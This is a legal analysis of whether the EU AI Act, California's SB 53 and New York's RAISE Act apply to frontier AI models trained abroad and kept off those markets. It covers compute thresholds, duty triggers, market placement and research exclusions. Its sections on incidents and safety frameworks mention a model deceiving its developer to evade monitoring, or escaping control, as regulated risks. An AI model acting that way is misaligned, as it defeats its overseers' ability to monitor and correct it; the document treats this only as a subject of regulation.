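# Whether the EU, California and New York frontier AI laws reach models trained abroad and never marketed there

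## The three laws and what it means to keep a model off the market

Three laws place duties on the companies that build the most powerful AI models: the European Union's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act). Legislators wrote them with serious accidents and misuse in mind, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or one that escapes its developer's control.

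The laws differ in what must happen before a duty applies. Suppose a company trains a very large model in Singapore, runs it on its own servers there and lets only its own engineers use it. As the statutes are worded, that company can fall outside the EU's rules and still, if it is big enough, have to publish a safety plan under California's law. Whether a Californian court could make the company publish one is a harder question, which the statute's wording does not settle.

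### The laws as they stand in December 2026

For developers of large models, the relevant part of the AI Act is its set of duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can competently do a wide range of tasks. A provider is whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they trained on, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

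These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but a provider that put a model on the market before that date generally has until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Enforcement by the Commission, acting through its AI Office, began on 2 August 2026. The Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, require a provider to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines run up to €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Omnibus, an amending regulation that took effect in July 2026, postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk systems but did not change the dates for general-purpose models. The European Commission's online answer for businesses, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, presents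 "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the AI Office's preferred first tool, so formal penalties may be slow to appear.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, the date in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It regulates frontier developers, meaning persons who have trained, or have begun to train, a frontier model. Heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, counted with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding year. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports that the law requires. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. One detail is easy to miss in the full text, which is available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry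 in an online collection of AI laws. The penalty clause covers large frontier developers only. A smaller frontier developer still has to publish a report when it releases a model and still has to report incidents, but the chapter attaches no civil penalty to its failure to do so. (The statute's whistleblower rules sit in the Labor Code and carry remedies of their own, which employees can pursue against a frontier developer of any size.)

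In November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*). *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (Scripps News, 2026) describes the accusations as public nuisance and deceptive safety claims. The suit shows that Bonta is willing to go to court over how a developer builds its models, but it is little evidence of whether Californian law reaches foreign developers, since OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco.

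New York's law has two versions, and summaries of the first are still in circulation. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 after agreeing changes with legislators, and signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026. The amendment replaced the original article with one that closely follows California's, with the same compute and $500 million revenue thresholds. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 no developer has obligations under it yet. Comparisons from 2025, such as the one in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, list fines of up to $10 million and $30 million and a ban on deploying models that pose an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", neither of which is in the final law.

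The provisions that survive are in Senate bill 8828, the amendment published by the New York State Senate. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million from a large frontier developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A new office within the Department of Financial Services receives reports and can write further rules. Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement with that office, covering their ownership and contacts, and pay a share of its running costs. If a developer fails to file, the office can fine it $1,000 a day, on top of the unpaid share.

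### Whether federal law has displaced the state laws

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. SB 53 includes a clause under which it does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it. Considerable political effort to pre-empt state AI laws has so far been unsuccessful. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), published on 29 November, lists the three main federal attempts of the preceding year, none of which is a statute. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. In March 2026, the White House published a framework for legislation. In July, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, sought comment on a draft policy statement under which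 a law like Colorado's AI Act would give way where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme.

No court has filled the gap. The closest test was in Colorado, where the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over the state's AI Act, but the state replaced the act in May 2026 before any judge ruled. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. Butler is an advocate in this dispute, but his argument rests on the ordinary constitutional principle that displacing state law takes a federal law. An executive order addressed to federal agencies does not by itself repeal California or New York law.

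Congress could override the state laws, and several drafts would have done so. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported one in June from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) analyzed draft legislation from the same month and concluded that its language could pre-empt state laws on frontier developers. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a text that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws.

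The bill to watch at the end of 2026 is the FRONTIER Act, again from Obernolte and Trahan. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would bar new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. SB 53 and the RAISE Act consist largely of rules on risk transparency and incident reporting, so a broad version of that clause would affect most of both laws. But Trahan proposed in November to turn the clause into "floor preemption", which would preserve any state law more protective than the federal one, and Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. Under that proposal, someone would have to decide whether, for example, New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is more protective than whatever Congress chose. Both state laws remain as passed for now, but anyone relying on them well into 2027 should check for federal preemption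 first.

### Three compute thresholds and one worked example

All three laws use the amount of computing that went into training as a rough proxy for how capable, and so how dangerous, a model may be. They measure it in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the Commission's guidelines treat 10^23 FLOP, together with an ability to generate content such as language or images, as the indicative mark of a general-purpose AI model. The number is only a guide, because the legal definition depends on what the model can do. At 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk. The state laws set their threshold ten times higher than that. They define a frontier model as a foundation model (one with broad training data and a wide range of possible uses)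 trained with more than 10^26 operations. Both states count integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by switching to integer arithmetic.

Developers rarely publish a figure for compute, but a rule of thumb gets close enough for most purposes:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations each parameter takes part in per token. About two (a multiplication and an addition) occur when the model makes its prediction, and about four more occur when the training procedure works out how to adjust the parameter. If a model activates only some of its parameters for each token, the formula uses only the number activated.

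Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. Training would take 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations. That is almost a thousand times the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model and nearly ten times the systemic-risk threshold, so the model would be among the most closely regulated in the EU if it reached the market there. It would not be a frontier model in California or New York, because it falls 4% short of the state threshold.

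Only another 1.7 trillion tokens of training would close the gap. Both state laws also count the compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. If the developer uses a further 20% on such work, the total rises to about 1.15 × 10^26 and the model exceeds every threshold. Reinforcement learning needs particular care in this count. The model makes many attempts at a task and the procedure rewards the good ones, so the developer uses compute to generate the attempts as well as to adjust the parameters. The rule of thumb covers only tokens the model trains on, so it misses attempts that the developer generates and discards. The statutes refer to computing "for" reinforcement learning and make no exception for generating attempts, so a cautious developer would count that compute too.

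Under both the California and New York laws, a person who starts training a frontier model becomes a frontier developer if that person has used, or "intends to use", enough computing to pass the threshold of 10^26 operations. A company that plans from the outset to use 1.15 × 10^26 operations therefore has a weak argument that the laws don't apply until it has used 10^26.

The threshold can also leave out capable models. Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, can produce a strong model with far less compute. New York's original bill expressly covered distilled models, but the final definition omits them, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports.

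### The four triggers

Compute determines whether a model is the kind these laws regulate. Each duty also needs a trigger to apply, and the three laws together have four triggers: training the model, using it internally, releasing it, and discovering an incident. The table lists the main duty attached to each.

| Trigger | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Provider notifies the Commission that it is developing a model with systemic risk | Large frontier developer publishes and follows a safety framework | As in California, plus a disclosure statement |
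| Internal use | Only where the use counts as placing the model on the market | Large frontier developer sends the state summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, by default every three months | As in California |
| Release | Almost all duties on providers | Frontier developer publishes a transparency report | As in California |
| Incident | Provider of a model with systemic risk reports serious incidents | Frontier developer reports within 15 days of discovery | Frontier developer reports within 72 hours |

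The framework in the first row is the safety plan from the Singapore example, a document that sets out how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risks. Both states define these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Internal use means use only within the organisation that developed the model. The EU's term for release is "placing on the market", which means supplying a model commercially on the Union market for the first time, whether the recipient will use it or pass it on. The states' term is "deploy", which means making a frontier model available to a third party, unless the purpose is mainly to develop or evaluate it, so lending a model to an outside testing firm is not deployment.

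For the state laws, the incident row refers to critical safety incidents, a short list of events that mostly involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. This counts as an incident even if nobody is hurt, and it can happen in a laboratory months before any release, or with a model the developer never meant to release.

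### Product law and developer law

The EU based the AI Act on its product-safety rules, such as those for toys and machinery, which apply when a product is supplied. The toy rules don't cover a dangerous prototype kept in a toymaker's workshop until someone puts it on sale. The provisions on general-purpose models work the same way. A developer becomes a provider by placing a model on the market, and the AI Office's heaviest powers, withdrawal and recall, make sense only for a model already on the market. The early notice in the table fits this scheme awkwardly because it falls due while the model is still in development, but the duty to give it still falls on a provider.

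California's law regulates developers. A company becomes a frontier developer by training a model, whether or not it sells the model or has customers, and the definition doesn't mention California. Some of the developer's duties apply only when it releases a model, while others apply regardless. The framework that large frontier developers must write suggests that legislators intended this. It must describe how the developer secures "unreleased model weights" (the parameters, which a thief could copy and run) and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades its overseers. Those requirements would serve little purpose in a law that covered only products on sale.

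An unsold model can trigger SB 53's requirements for a framework and for summaries on internal use, since neither depends on deployment. The Future of Privacy Forum's description of SB 53 as focusing on "deployment-stage obligations" is therefore misleading for such models, but it is fair as a comparison with SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to have safety protocols and a means of full shutdown before they started training, and SB 53 dropped those conditions.

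New York adopted California's definitions but limited its law to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an alert by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the law as applying to developers who make their models available in New York. The statute's wording is broader, because a model may be operating in New York even if no one there can buy it.

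If the company in Singapore decides not to sell its model in Europe, it does not trigger most of the EU Act's rules. Deciding not to sell in California removes only the SB 53 duties tied to deployment, and only if the company offers the model to no outsiders anywhere, because the definition of "deploy" has no geographical limit either.

### What to find out first

Arguments about whether a law reaches a particular model often go wrong because the parties have different facts in mind, so it helps to write down six facts at the start.

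- The total compute, stage by stage and with dates, including any training still to come. A developer close to 10^26 needs a running total.
- Who developed the model, down to the legal entity. As Davis Wright Tremaine observe of the New York law, companies that only use, license, host or build applications on other people's models are not frontier developers. A company that does heavy further training on someone else's model is in a less comfortable position, because the statutes add the original run to the later modifications without spelling out whether both must be the work of the same developer.
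- Where the model runs. This means the location of the servers, including rented ones and backups, and of any product or internal tool that calls on the model.
- Who can use it, and from where. Staff in a Paris or New York office who log in to a server in Singapore belong on the list, as do contractors, outside testers, sister companies and customers of any service that relies on the model behind the scenes.
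- The revenue of the whole corporate group for the preceding calendar year. Both states count affiliates, so a small laboratory with a rich parent can be a large frontier developer. The EU's duties have no revenue floor, though turnover does affect the size of a fine.
- Where the staff sit, and what they do. Researchers who work on a model from Manhattan may mean that the company is partly developing it in New York, and an employee in California who is responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents may have whistleblower rights there.

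The first question is compute, because a model trained with less than 10^26 operations, with no plan to train it further, falls outside the two states' rules on frontier models. The EU question is then whether anyone has placed the model on the Union market. If nobody has, the developer still needs to know whether an exclusion for research or pre-market work applies, whether a planned release brings duties forward into the training period, and whether another company's product could bring the model onto that market. For California, the developer has to separate the duties that start with training from those that start with release, and then measure its group revenue. For New York, it has to ask where the model is developed, deployed or operating. Last, it has to consider incidents and staff, even if the model seems to be outside all three laws, because an accident or a worried employee can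 reopen the question of whether they apply.

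## Deciding whether a model has been placed on the EU market

Under EU law, a developer becomes the provider of a general-purpose AI model, and takes on a provider's duties, only by placing the model on the Union market. For the company in Singapore that uses its model only in-house, most of the EU analysis depends on what counts as placing a model on the market. A model has very probably not been placed on the market if nobody in the Union uses it and it supports nothing sold there. The question is harder if staff in a European office use the model, or if it supports a product sold in the Union.

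### Models and systems in the Act's articles

Under Article 2(1)(a), as quoted in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), the Act applies to providers that place AI systems or general-purpose AI models on the Union market, or put AI systems into service in the Union. It applies wherever the provider has its seat, so a head office in Singapore does not exempt a provider. The provision doesn't mention where a model is trained.

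The list has no entry for putting a model into service. That omission matters because the EU AI Act distinguishes models from systems. A model is the trained network itself, such as a file of parameters on a server. It becomes a system, such as a chatbot, when someone adds the parts that make it usable. *Recital 97* gives a user interface as an example of such a part.

Four definitions in Article 3 fill in the detail:

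- **Provider**, Article 3(3): whoever develops a system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and, under its own name or trademark, places it on the market. For a system, putting it into service is enough.
- **Placing on the market**, Article 3(9): the "first making available" of a system or a general-purpose model on the Union market.
- **Making available on the market**, Article 3(10): supplying a system or a general-purpose model, paid or free, "in the course of a commercial activity", for distribution or use on the Union market.
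- **Putting into service**, Article 3(11): the supply of a system for first use, either directly to a deployer (a person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority) or "for own use in the Union", in both cases for the system's intended purpose.

Only the definition of "putting into service" mentions own use, and it covers only systems. As the articles are worded, a developer that runs a model for its own purposes without building it into a system has supplied it to nobody and is not its provider. If the developer builds the model into an internal tool and uses that tool in the Union, it may become the provider of a system, a different status with different duties. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers, explains that the rules for systems depend on the context of use, whereas the rules for general-purpose models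 apply however the model is eventually used.

The definitions leave "supply" and "on the Union market" unexplained. The usual place to look for help is the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, because the AI Act borrows its vocabulary from those rules. In a passage that Pistillo quotes, the guide limits making available on the Union market to products intended for end use on that market. A developer that supplies a model only to customers in Japan, for use in Japan, has therefore not made it available in the Union. (If one of those customers builds a product and sells it in Europe, the analysis changes, and separate rules decide which company answers for the model.)

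### The Commission's examples

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain, in paragraph 53, nine examples of how a developer places a model on the market. Eight of them involve getting the model, or a product that contains it, to somebody else on the Union market for the first time:

- in a software library or package
- through an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send requests to the model
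- as an upload to a public catalogue, hub or repository for direct download
- as a physical copy
- through a cloud computing service
- by copying it onto a customer's own infrastructure
- inside a chatbot with a web interface
- inside a mobile application offered through app stores

A company can easily place a model on the EU market by accident. Posting the model's parameters in a public repository probably counts if people in the EU can download them, even if the company charges nothing and never had European customers in mind.

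The remaining example matters most for a model that stays in-house. In the Commission's view, a developer also places a model on the market when it uses the model in internal processes that either affect the rights of people in the Union or are "essential for providing a product or service" to others. Suppose the Singapore company sells payroll software to French firms. The software doesn't contain the large model, but every night the model, running in Singapore, calculates the deductions that appear on the payslips. The service would be unusable without the model. Or suppose the company sells nothing in Europe but uses the model to reject applicants for a job in Madrid. That could affect the applicants' rights, such as their right not to be discriminated against.

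In the example about essential processes, the clause on products and services has no geographical limit, although the clause on rights mentions persons in the Union and the other eight examples all mention the Union market. Taken literally, it would cover a company in Singapore that uses its model to serve customers there. The Commission can hardly have meant that. Under paragraph 54, readers are to interpret the examples in line with the Blue Guide and with Article 3(9) and (10), which require a Union market, and to assess each case on its facts. The sensible reading is that the product or service must reach third parties in the Union.

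"Essential" is harder to interpret, since neither the Act nor the guidelines define it. Developers of large models now use them to write code, generate training data and test other models. An unreleased model in Singapore might, for example, write much of the code for a smaller model that the company sells in Europe. The Commission's phrase concerns *providing* a product, which more naturally describes running and delivering it than having once developed it, though one can argue that the unreleased model was essential because the product wouldn't exist without it. A rough test, which has no official standing, is whether the European service would stop or become clearly worse if the company switched off the internal model tomorrow. By this test, the model is essential to the payroll service but not to a finished product whose code it helped to write last year. A live service whose traffic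 the model screens for abuse is closer to the payroll case.

The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission, which has exclusive power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models, states in paragraph 9 that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines' interpretation.

The guidelines are dated 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown dates them 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another, but these look like mistakes rather than signs of a new version, because its description of the content matches the 2025 text and the European Commission's download page still offered the 2025 guidelines in late August 2026. Pistillo cites the guidelines under a second document number, also from 2025, and quotes the example about internal processes from that document.

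The AI Omnibus of July 2026 narrowed the Act's definition of "safety component", but the law firm Mayer Brown lists no change to "provider", "placing on the market" or "putting into service". Its list is decent evidence that those definitions are unchanged, but anyone relying on the exact wording should check the consolidated text of the Act.

### Internal use in Recital 97

The Commission's example about internal processes comes from Recital 97. Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. Five statements in Recital 97 are relevant to a model that its developer keeps in-house, and they support different conclusions.

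Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, the duties on providers apply "once" a model is on the market. If a provider builds its own model into its own system and then makes the system available on the market or puts it into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market", and the duties for models apply alongside those for systems. The European Commission repeats this in paragraph 56 of its guidelines. The rule closes much of the gap in Article 2(1)(a), where only systems can be put into service, because a developer that puts its system into service is treated as having placed its model inside that system on the market.

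The duties for models should "in any case not apply" when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes, provided both that those processes are not essential for a product or service to third parties and that the rights of natural persons are not affected. The most capable models, those with systemic risk, "should always be subject to the relevant obligations" because they could do serious harm. The definition of a general-purpose model should leave out models used solely for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market, a point that belongs with the exclusions in Article 2(6) and 2(8).

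For example, staff in a company's Berlin office might use a drafting assistant that the company built on its own model, which took 10^24 FLOP to train. The assistant is a system that the company has put into service for its own use in the Union, so the model counts as being on the market under the sentence on integration. The exemption removes the duties if the staff only draft internal memos, but probably not if they use the assistant to decide which customers' complaints to uphold.

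The Commission's guidelines go further than the recital. Under the recital, the duties do not apply when both conditions hold. If one condition fails, someone must still show that the developer supplied the model on the Union market or put a system containing it into service there before the duties apply. The guidelines list use in essential internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market, so a use that merely falls outside the recital's exemption can make the developer a provider.

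This makes little difference for the Berlin office, since a system is already in use in the Union. It matters much more for the payroll company. The Commission could argue that the company's French customers use the model indirectly, much as a chatbot's users do. The company could reply that its customers use payroll software and that it has supplied the model to nobody. The company's reply is closer to the wording of Article 3(10), but the Act's purpose supports the Commission's argument, since a developer could otherwise avoid the duties just by offering customers a product built on the model instead of the model itself.

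### Whether models with systemic risk lose the exemption

The word "always" matters most to developers of the largest models. The EU's compute threshold for systemic risk is a tenth of the one used by California and New York, so a general-purpose model above the states' threshold will count as a model with systemic risk in the EU unless its developer persuades the Commission otherwise.

In its late 2024 questions and answers, the European Commission read the sentence as a limit on the internal-use exemption. A model built into the provider's own system counts as placed on the market unless it meets the familiar conditions on essential processes and people's rights and also carries no systemic risk. The Commission kept this test in an early 2025 version. On that view, if the Berlin drafting assistant ran on a model trained with 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the company would owe the full set of duties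 even if its staff used it only to write internal memos.

The July 2025 guidelines omit the third condition from their parts on placing on the market and integration, and the European Commission also leaves it out of the short explanation that accompanies them. A developer would be unwise to treat this as a change of policy, because nothing in the guidelines contradicts the earlier answer and the Commission has given no reason for the omission. The omission could still mean that the Commission has softened its position.

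On the alternative reading, the obligations still apply only where there is some link to the Union market. The recital refers to the "relevant" obligations, and the obligations in the Act's articles fall on providers, who by definition have placed a model on the market. "Always" then means that a provider cannot use a model's special circumstances to escape those obligations. The Act treats open-source models this way. It waives some transparency duties for models released under a free licence, but not for those with systemic risk. Nobody takes that exception to cover open models that never reach the Union.

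Each side has a good point. The sentence on systemic risk directly follows the internal-use exemption and would add very little if it didn't limit that exemption. Its stated reason, the harm such models could do, also applies whether or not the developer sells anything. But if "always" meant that no link to the Union market was needed, the Act would govern every very large model in the world, even one that a company in Brazil trained and used only there, and no article supports so broad a reach.

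The Commission's test starts with a system that the provider has made available on the market or put into service, and putting a system into service for one's own use means using it "in the Union". The third condition only removes an exemption from a company that already has this link. A model with systemic risk therefore stays outside the Act, even on the Commission's stricter test, if staff use it only in Singapore and no product or service that reaches Europe relies on it. The two readings differ on companies, such as the one with the Berlin office, that use their own model in the Union but supply it to no one there.

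The status of recitals in EU law supports the same conclusion. The Court of Justice held in *Casa Fleischhandels* (1989) that a recital may help to interpret a rule. But a recital cannot derogate from the provisions of the law it introduces, for which Pistillo cites a line of judgments from *Nilsson* (1998) to *Secab* (2026). A court could therefore use the sentence on systemic risk to decide how far the internal-use exemption goes, but not to waive the requirement in Article 2(1)(a) that the provider place the model on the market in the Union.

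This limit also weakens the parts of Recital 97 that favor developers. The internal-use exemption does not appear in any article, and neither does the rule that integrating a model into a system places it on the market. If a court decided that the definition of making available covers a company's own use, a developer relying only on the recital would be in a weak position. Its better argument is that, under the definitions, it has supplied the model to nobody, with the exemption as a fallback.

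### Pistillo's case for covering internal use

Matteo Pistillo has made the most detailed argument that the Act reaches models in internal use. An early version appeared in December 2025, with a summary in *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), published by Apollo Research, an AI safety laboratory. Pistillo revised it in May 2026 as a chapter for a legal commentary on the Act. Both versions treat the question as open, but reject the view that general-purpose models fall outside the Act merely because their developer hasn't released them. Internal use can also matter for models that are later released. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release.

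Pistillo's preferred argument relies on the company integrating the model into a system. A model is of little use to a company until the company connects it to tools, code, data and computing power and gives it permission to use them, and doing so creates a system. Pistillo gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models and used to improve its data centres, its chip designs and the training of those models. When a company makes such a system available to its own staff in the Union, it puts the system into service for its own use. The system meets the requirement of an "intended purpose" because the company intends it for internal use. Under Recital 97, the model inside the system then counts as being on the market. This argument excludes only models that a company never builds into a working system, and there are few of those.

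Pistillo adds that the opposite result would be strange, because the Act would apply to internal systems built on narrow models but not to those built on general-purpose models, which can do more damage. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an internal system built on a general-purpose model is still a system, so the rules for systems would apply to it anyway, as Pistillo acknowledges in a footnote. Only the additional duties for models would not apply. In another footnote, Pistillo concedes that this result might even fit the legislators' design, since two other commentators, Patrick Van Eecke and Bartholomäus Regenhardt, describe those duties as a "light" version of the rules for systems.

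A more serious problem is the exemption for purely internal processes, which comes directly after the sentence the route depends on. Pistillo quotes the exemption in a footnote but doesn't account for it in the argument. Below the systemic-risk threshold, it excludes many of the models that the integration route would otherwise cover. Above the threshold, the route still works if the Commission was right in 2024 that such models can't use the exemption. The argument is therefore strongest for the largest models, which concern Pistillo most.

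In Apollo Research's summary of the first version, a model comes within the Act once its developer integrates it into a system, internal or external. The revised 2026 chapter makes clearer that the developer must also put the system into service. This addition is crucial for a foreign company, because a developer puts a system into service for its own use only if the system is used in the Union. Without that use, the model does not come within the Act by this route.

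Pistillo also considers a broader reading, under which internal use would itself place a model on the market, with no need for a system. This reading depends on the words "in the course of a commercial activity". The Blue Guide describes commercial activity as providing goods "in a business related context", and the EU's 2023 regulation on products linked to deforestation uses a definition that includes use in the trader's own business. If the phrase means the same thing in the AI Act, a company makes a model available on the market when it gives the model to its employees for their work.

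Pistillo rightly finds this reading less persuasive than the integration route. It strains the ordinary meaning of "market" and would leave almost no difference between placing a product on the market and putting it into service. The comparison with the deforestation regulation can also support the opposite conclusion. Legislators who wanted that regulation to include a company's own use wrote it into the definition. In the AI Act, they wrote it into the definition of putting into service, which applies only to systems. Pistillo cites the Commission's example about internal processes in support of the broad reading, but quotes only the words "internal processes". The full example covers processes that are essential to a product or service or that affect people's rights, which is much narrower than everything employees do at work.

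### Staff in an EU office who use a model hosted abroad

Suppose the Singapore company opens a Paris office with ten engineers but sells nothing in Europe. The engineers log in to a coding agent that runs on servers in Singapore and uses a model trained with 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The Act could apply to the agent, as a system, in more than one way. Pistillo gives staff in EU offices as an example of a developer's own use in the Union. The engineers might also be deployers under Article 2(1)(b), which covers deployers located in the Union wherever the system's developer is. The company seems the more natural deployer, though, because the engineers work under its authority. Article 2(1)(c) covers systems run from outside the Union if their output is used inside it. But being a deployer, or having a system's output used in Paris, doesn't make the company the provider of a general-purpose model.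 To treat it as one, the Commission would have to rely on the integration route, and so claim that the company has put the agent into service for its own use in the Union.

Whether remote access is use "in the Union" is unsettled, but the better view is probably that the users' location decides. Under the Blue Guide, a product is put into service when the end user first uses it within the Union, and the end users here are in Paris. The European Commission also counts access through an API or a cloud service as placing a model on the Union market, without making server location a condition. The company could argue that all the computing happens in Singapore, but it would be odd if the servers' location mattered for a company's own staff and not for its customers.

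If the agent is in service in the Union, the company needs the internal-use exemption, which it may struggle to get. Its engineers write code for products it sells in Asia. Recital 97 refers to a product or service for "third parties" without requiring them to be in the Union, so the Commission could argue that the agent's work is essential to those products. The company would answer that EU law does not cover products sold only in Asia. Even if that argument succeeded, the company might not get the exemption, because the model is nearly ten times over the systemic-risk threshold.

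Under the Commission's stricter test, ten engineers with a login could be enough to make the company a provider. It would then have all the duties that apply to a model with systemic risk. Because it is based outside the Union, it would also have to appoint an authorised representative there before the model reached the market. A company that wants to avoid the question can block its European offices from using the agent, or give staff there a model already on the Union market.

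If an engineer from Singapore opens the agent on a laptop during a two-day visit to Rome, the company has a fair argument that it never supplied the agent for use in the Union. Article 3(12) defines intended purpose by the provider's instructions and documentation, including the conditions of use they set. Written rules restricting the agent to offices outside the Union would therefore help, if the company enforces them and its access logs don't show weekly use from Rome.

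## Using the EU exclusions for research and pre-market work

A developer needs an exclusion only if the EU AI Act would otherwise apply. Suppose the company in Singapore uses a model only there, and neither the model's output nor anything else that depends on it reaches the Union. Under Article 2(1), the Act then doesn't apply, whether the company is doing pure science or building a product. The exclusions become useful once the company gives its Paris engineers access, sends a copy to a university in Germany or lets a few customers in Milan try a prototype. In each case the Commission could argue that the model is on the Union market, or that a system built on it is in service there, and the company may want to reply that it was only doing research.

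Three provisions can support that reply. Article 2(6) covers scientific research, Article 2(8) covers work before release, and Article 3(63) contains an exception within its definition of a general-purpose AI model. They stop applying at different times, so a developer that relies on the wrong one can lose its protection without noticing.

### What each provision covers

None of the three provisions lists the evidence a developer should keep, so the last column of the table is inferred from the conditions each one sets.

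| Provision | What it excludes | When it ends | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 2(6) | A system or model, with its output, that someone developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development | When someone uses it for another purpose | The original research plan, access records and a log of uses |
| Article 2(8) | Research, testing and development work on a system or model, even a commercial one | When the system or model goes on the market or into service | Dated training and test records, and the date when staff began ordinary use |
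| Article 3(63) | A model used for research, development or prototyping, which falls outside the definition of a general-purpose model | When the model goes on the market | Records of what staff used the model for and who received it |

Article 2(6) concerns a finished system or model in use, while Article 2(8) concerns the work of developing one. *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions to contemporary AI research* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026) therefore calls them the "scientific-use" and "development-phase" exemptions. The scientific-use exemption sets conditions on both why the developer built the system and how people use it. In one of the paper's examples, a university buys a lung cancer diagnosis system from a company purely for research, but the exemption does not apply because the company built the system for diagnosis.

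They find it harder to classify a melanoma detector that its developers began building for hospital use but decided halfway through to use only for research. The Act doesn't specify whether the "sole purpose" must hold from the first day, or whether a research model loses its exemption retroactively if it turns out to have commercial value. The more natural reading is that duties begin with the new use, but a quick move from laboratory to product would cast doubt on the developer's account of its original purpose. A research plan written before training is much better evidence of that purpose than a later explanation.

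Article 2(8) covers more purposes, since the developer can intend from the start to sell the result. But it does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which means temporarily testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. Meszaros and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic system that listens silently in a hospital room and sends its data back to the developer. This may count as real-world testing even though no doctor sees the output. The customers in Milan are a clearer case because they are trying the prototype for its intended purpose in their own businesses. Giving it to them, even free of charge, may itself place the model on the market.

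It can also be hard to tell when development ends. Pistillo quotes Anthropic's account of releasing snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 to its own staff late in training for "provisional internal use and evaluation", with wider uptake over time. A system goes into service on its first use for its intended purpose, so a handful of engineers probing a snapshot for faults are probably still testing it. Once engineers in Paris rely on it for their ordinary work, the company can hardly call that testing, even if training continues. Before that point, Article 2(8) covers "any" research, testing or development activity, which most naturally includes everything from early planning to the final safety training. (The duty to notify the Commission about some models during development fits awkwardly with this.)

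The exclusion in Article 3(63) is narrower. It removes a model from the definition of a general-purpose model, and so from the duties on those models, but the rules for systems still apply. The exclusion ends only when the model is placed on the market, not when it is put into service. This would protect an internal model for longer than Article 2(8) does, except that Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market once its provider puts a system containing it into service.

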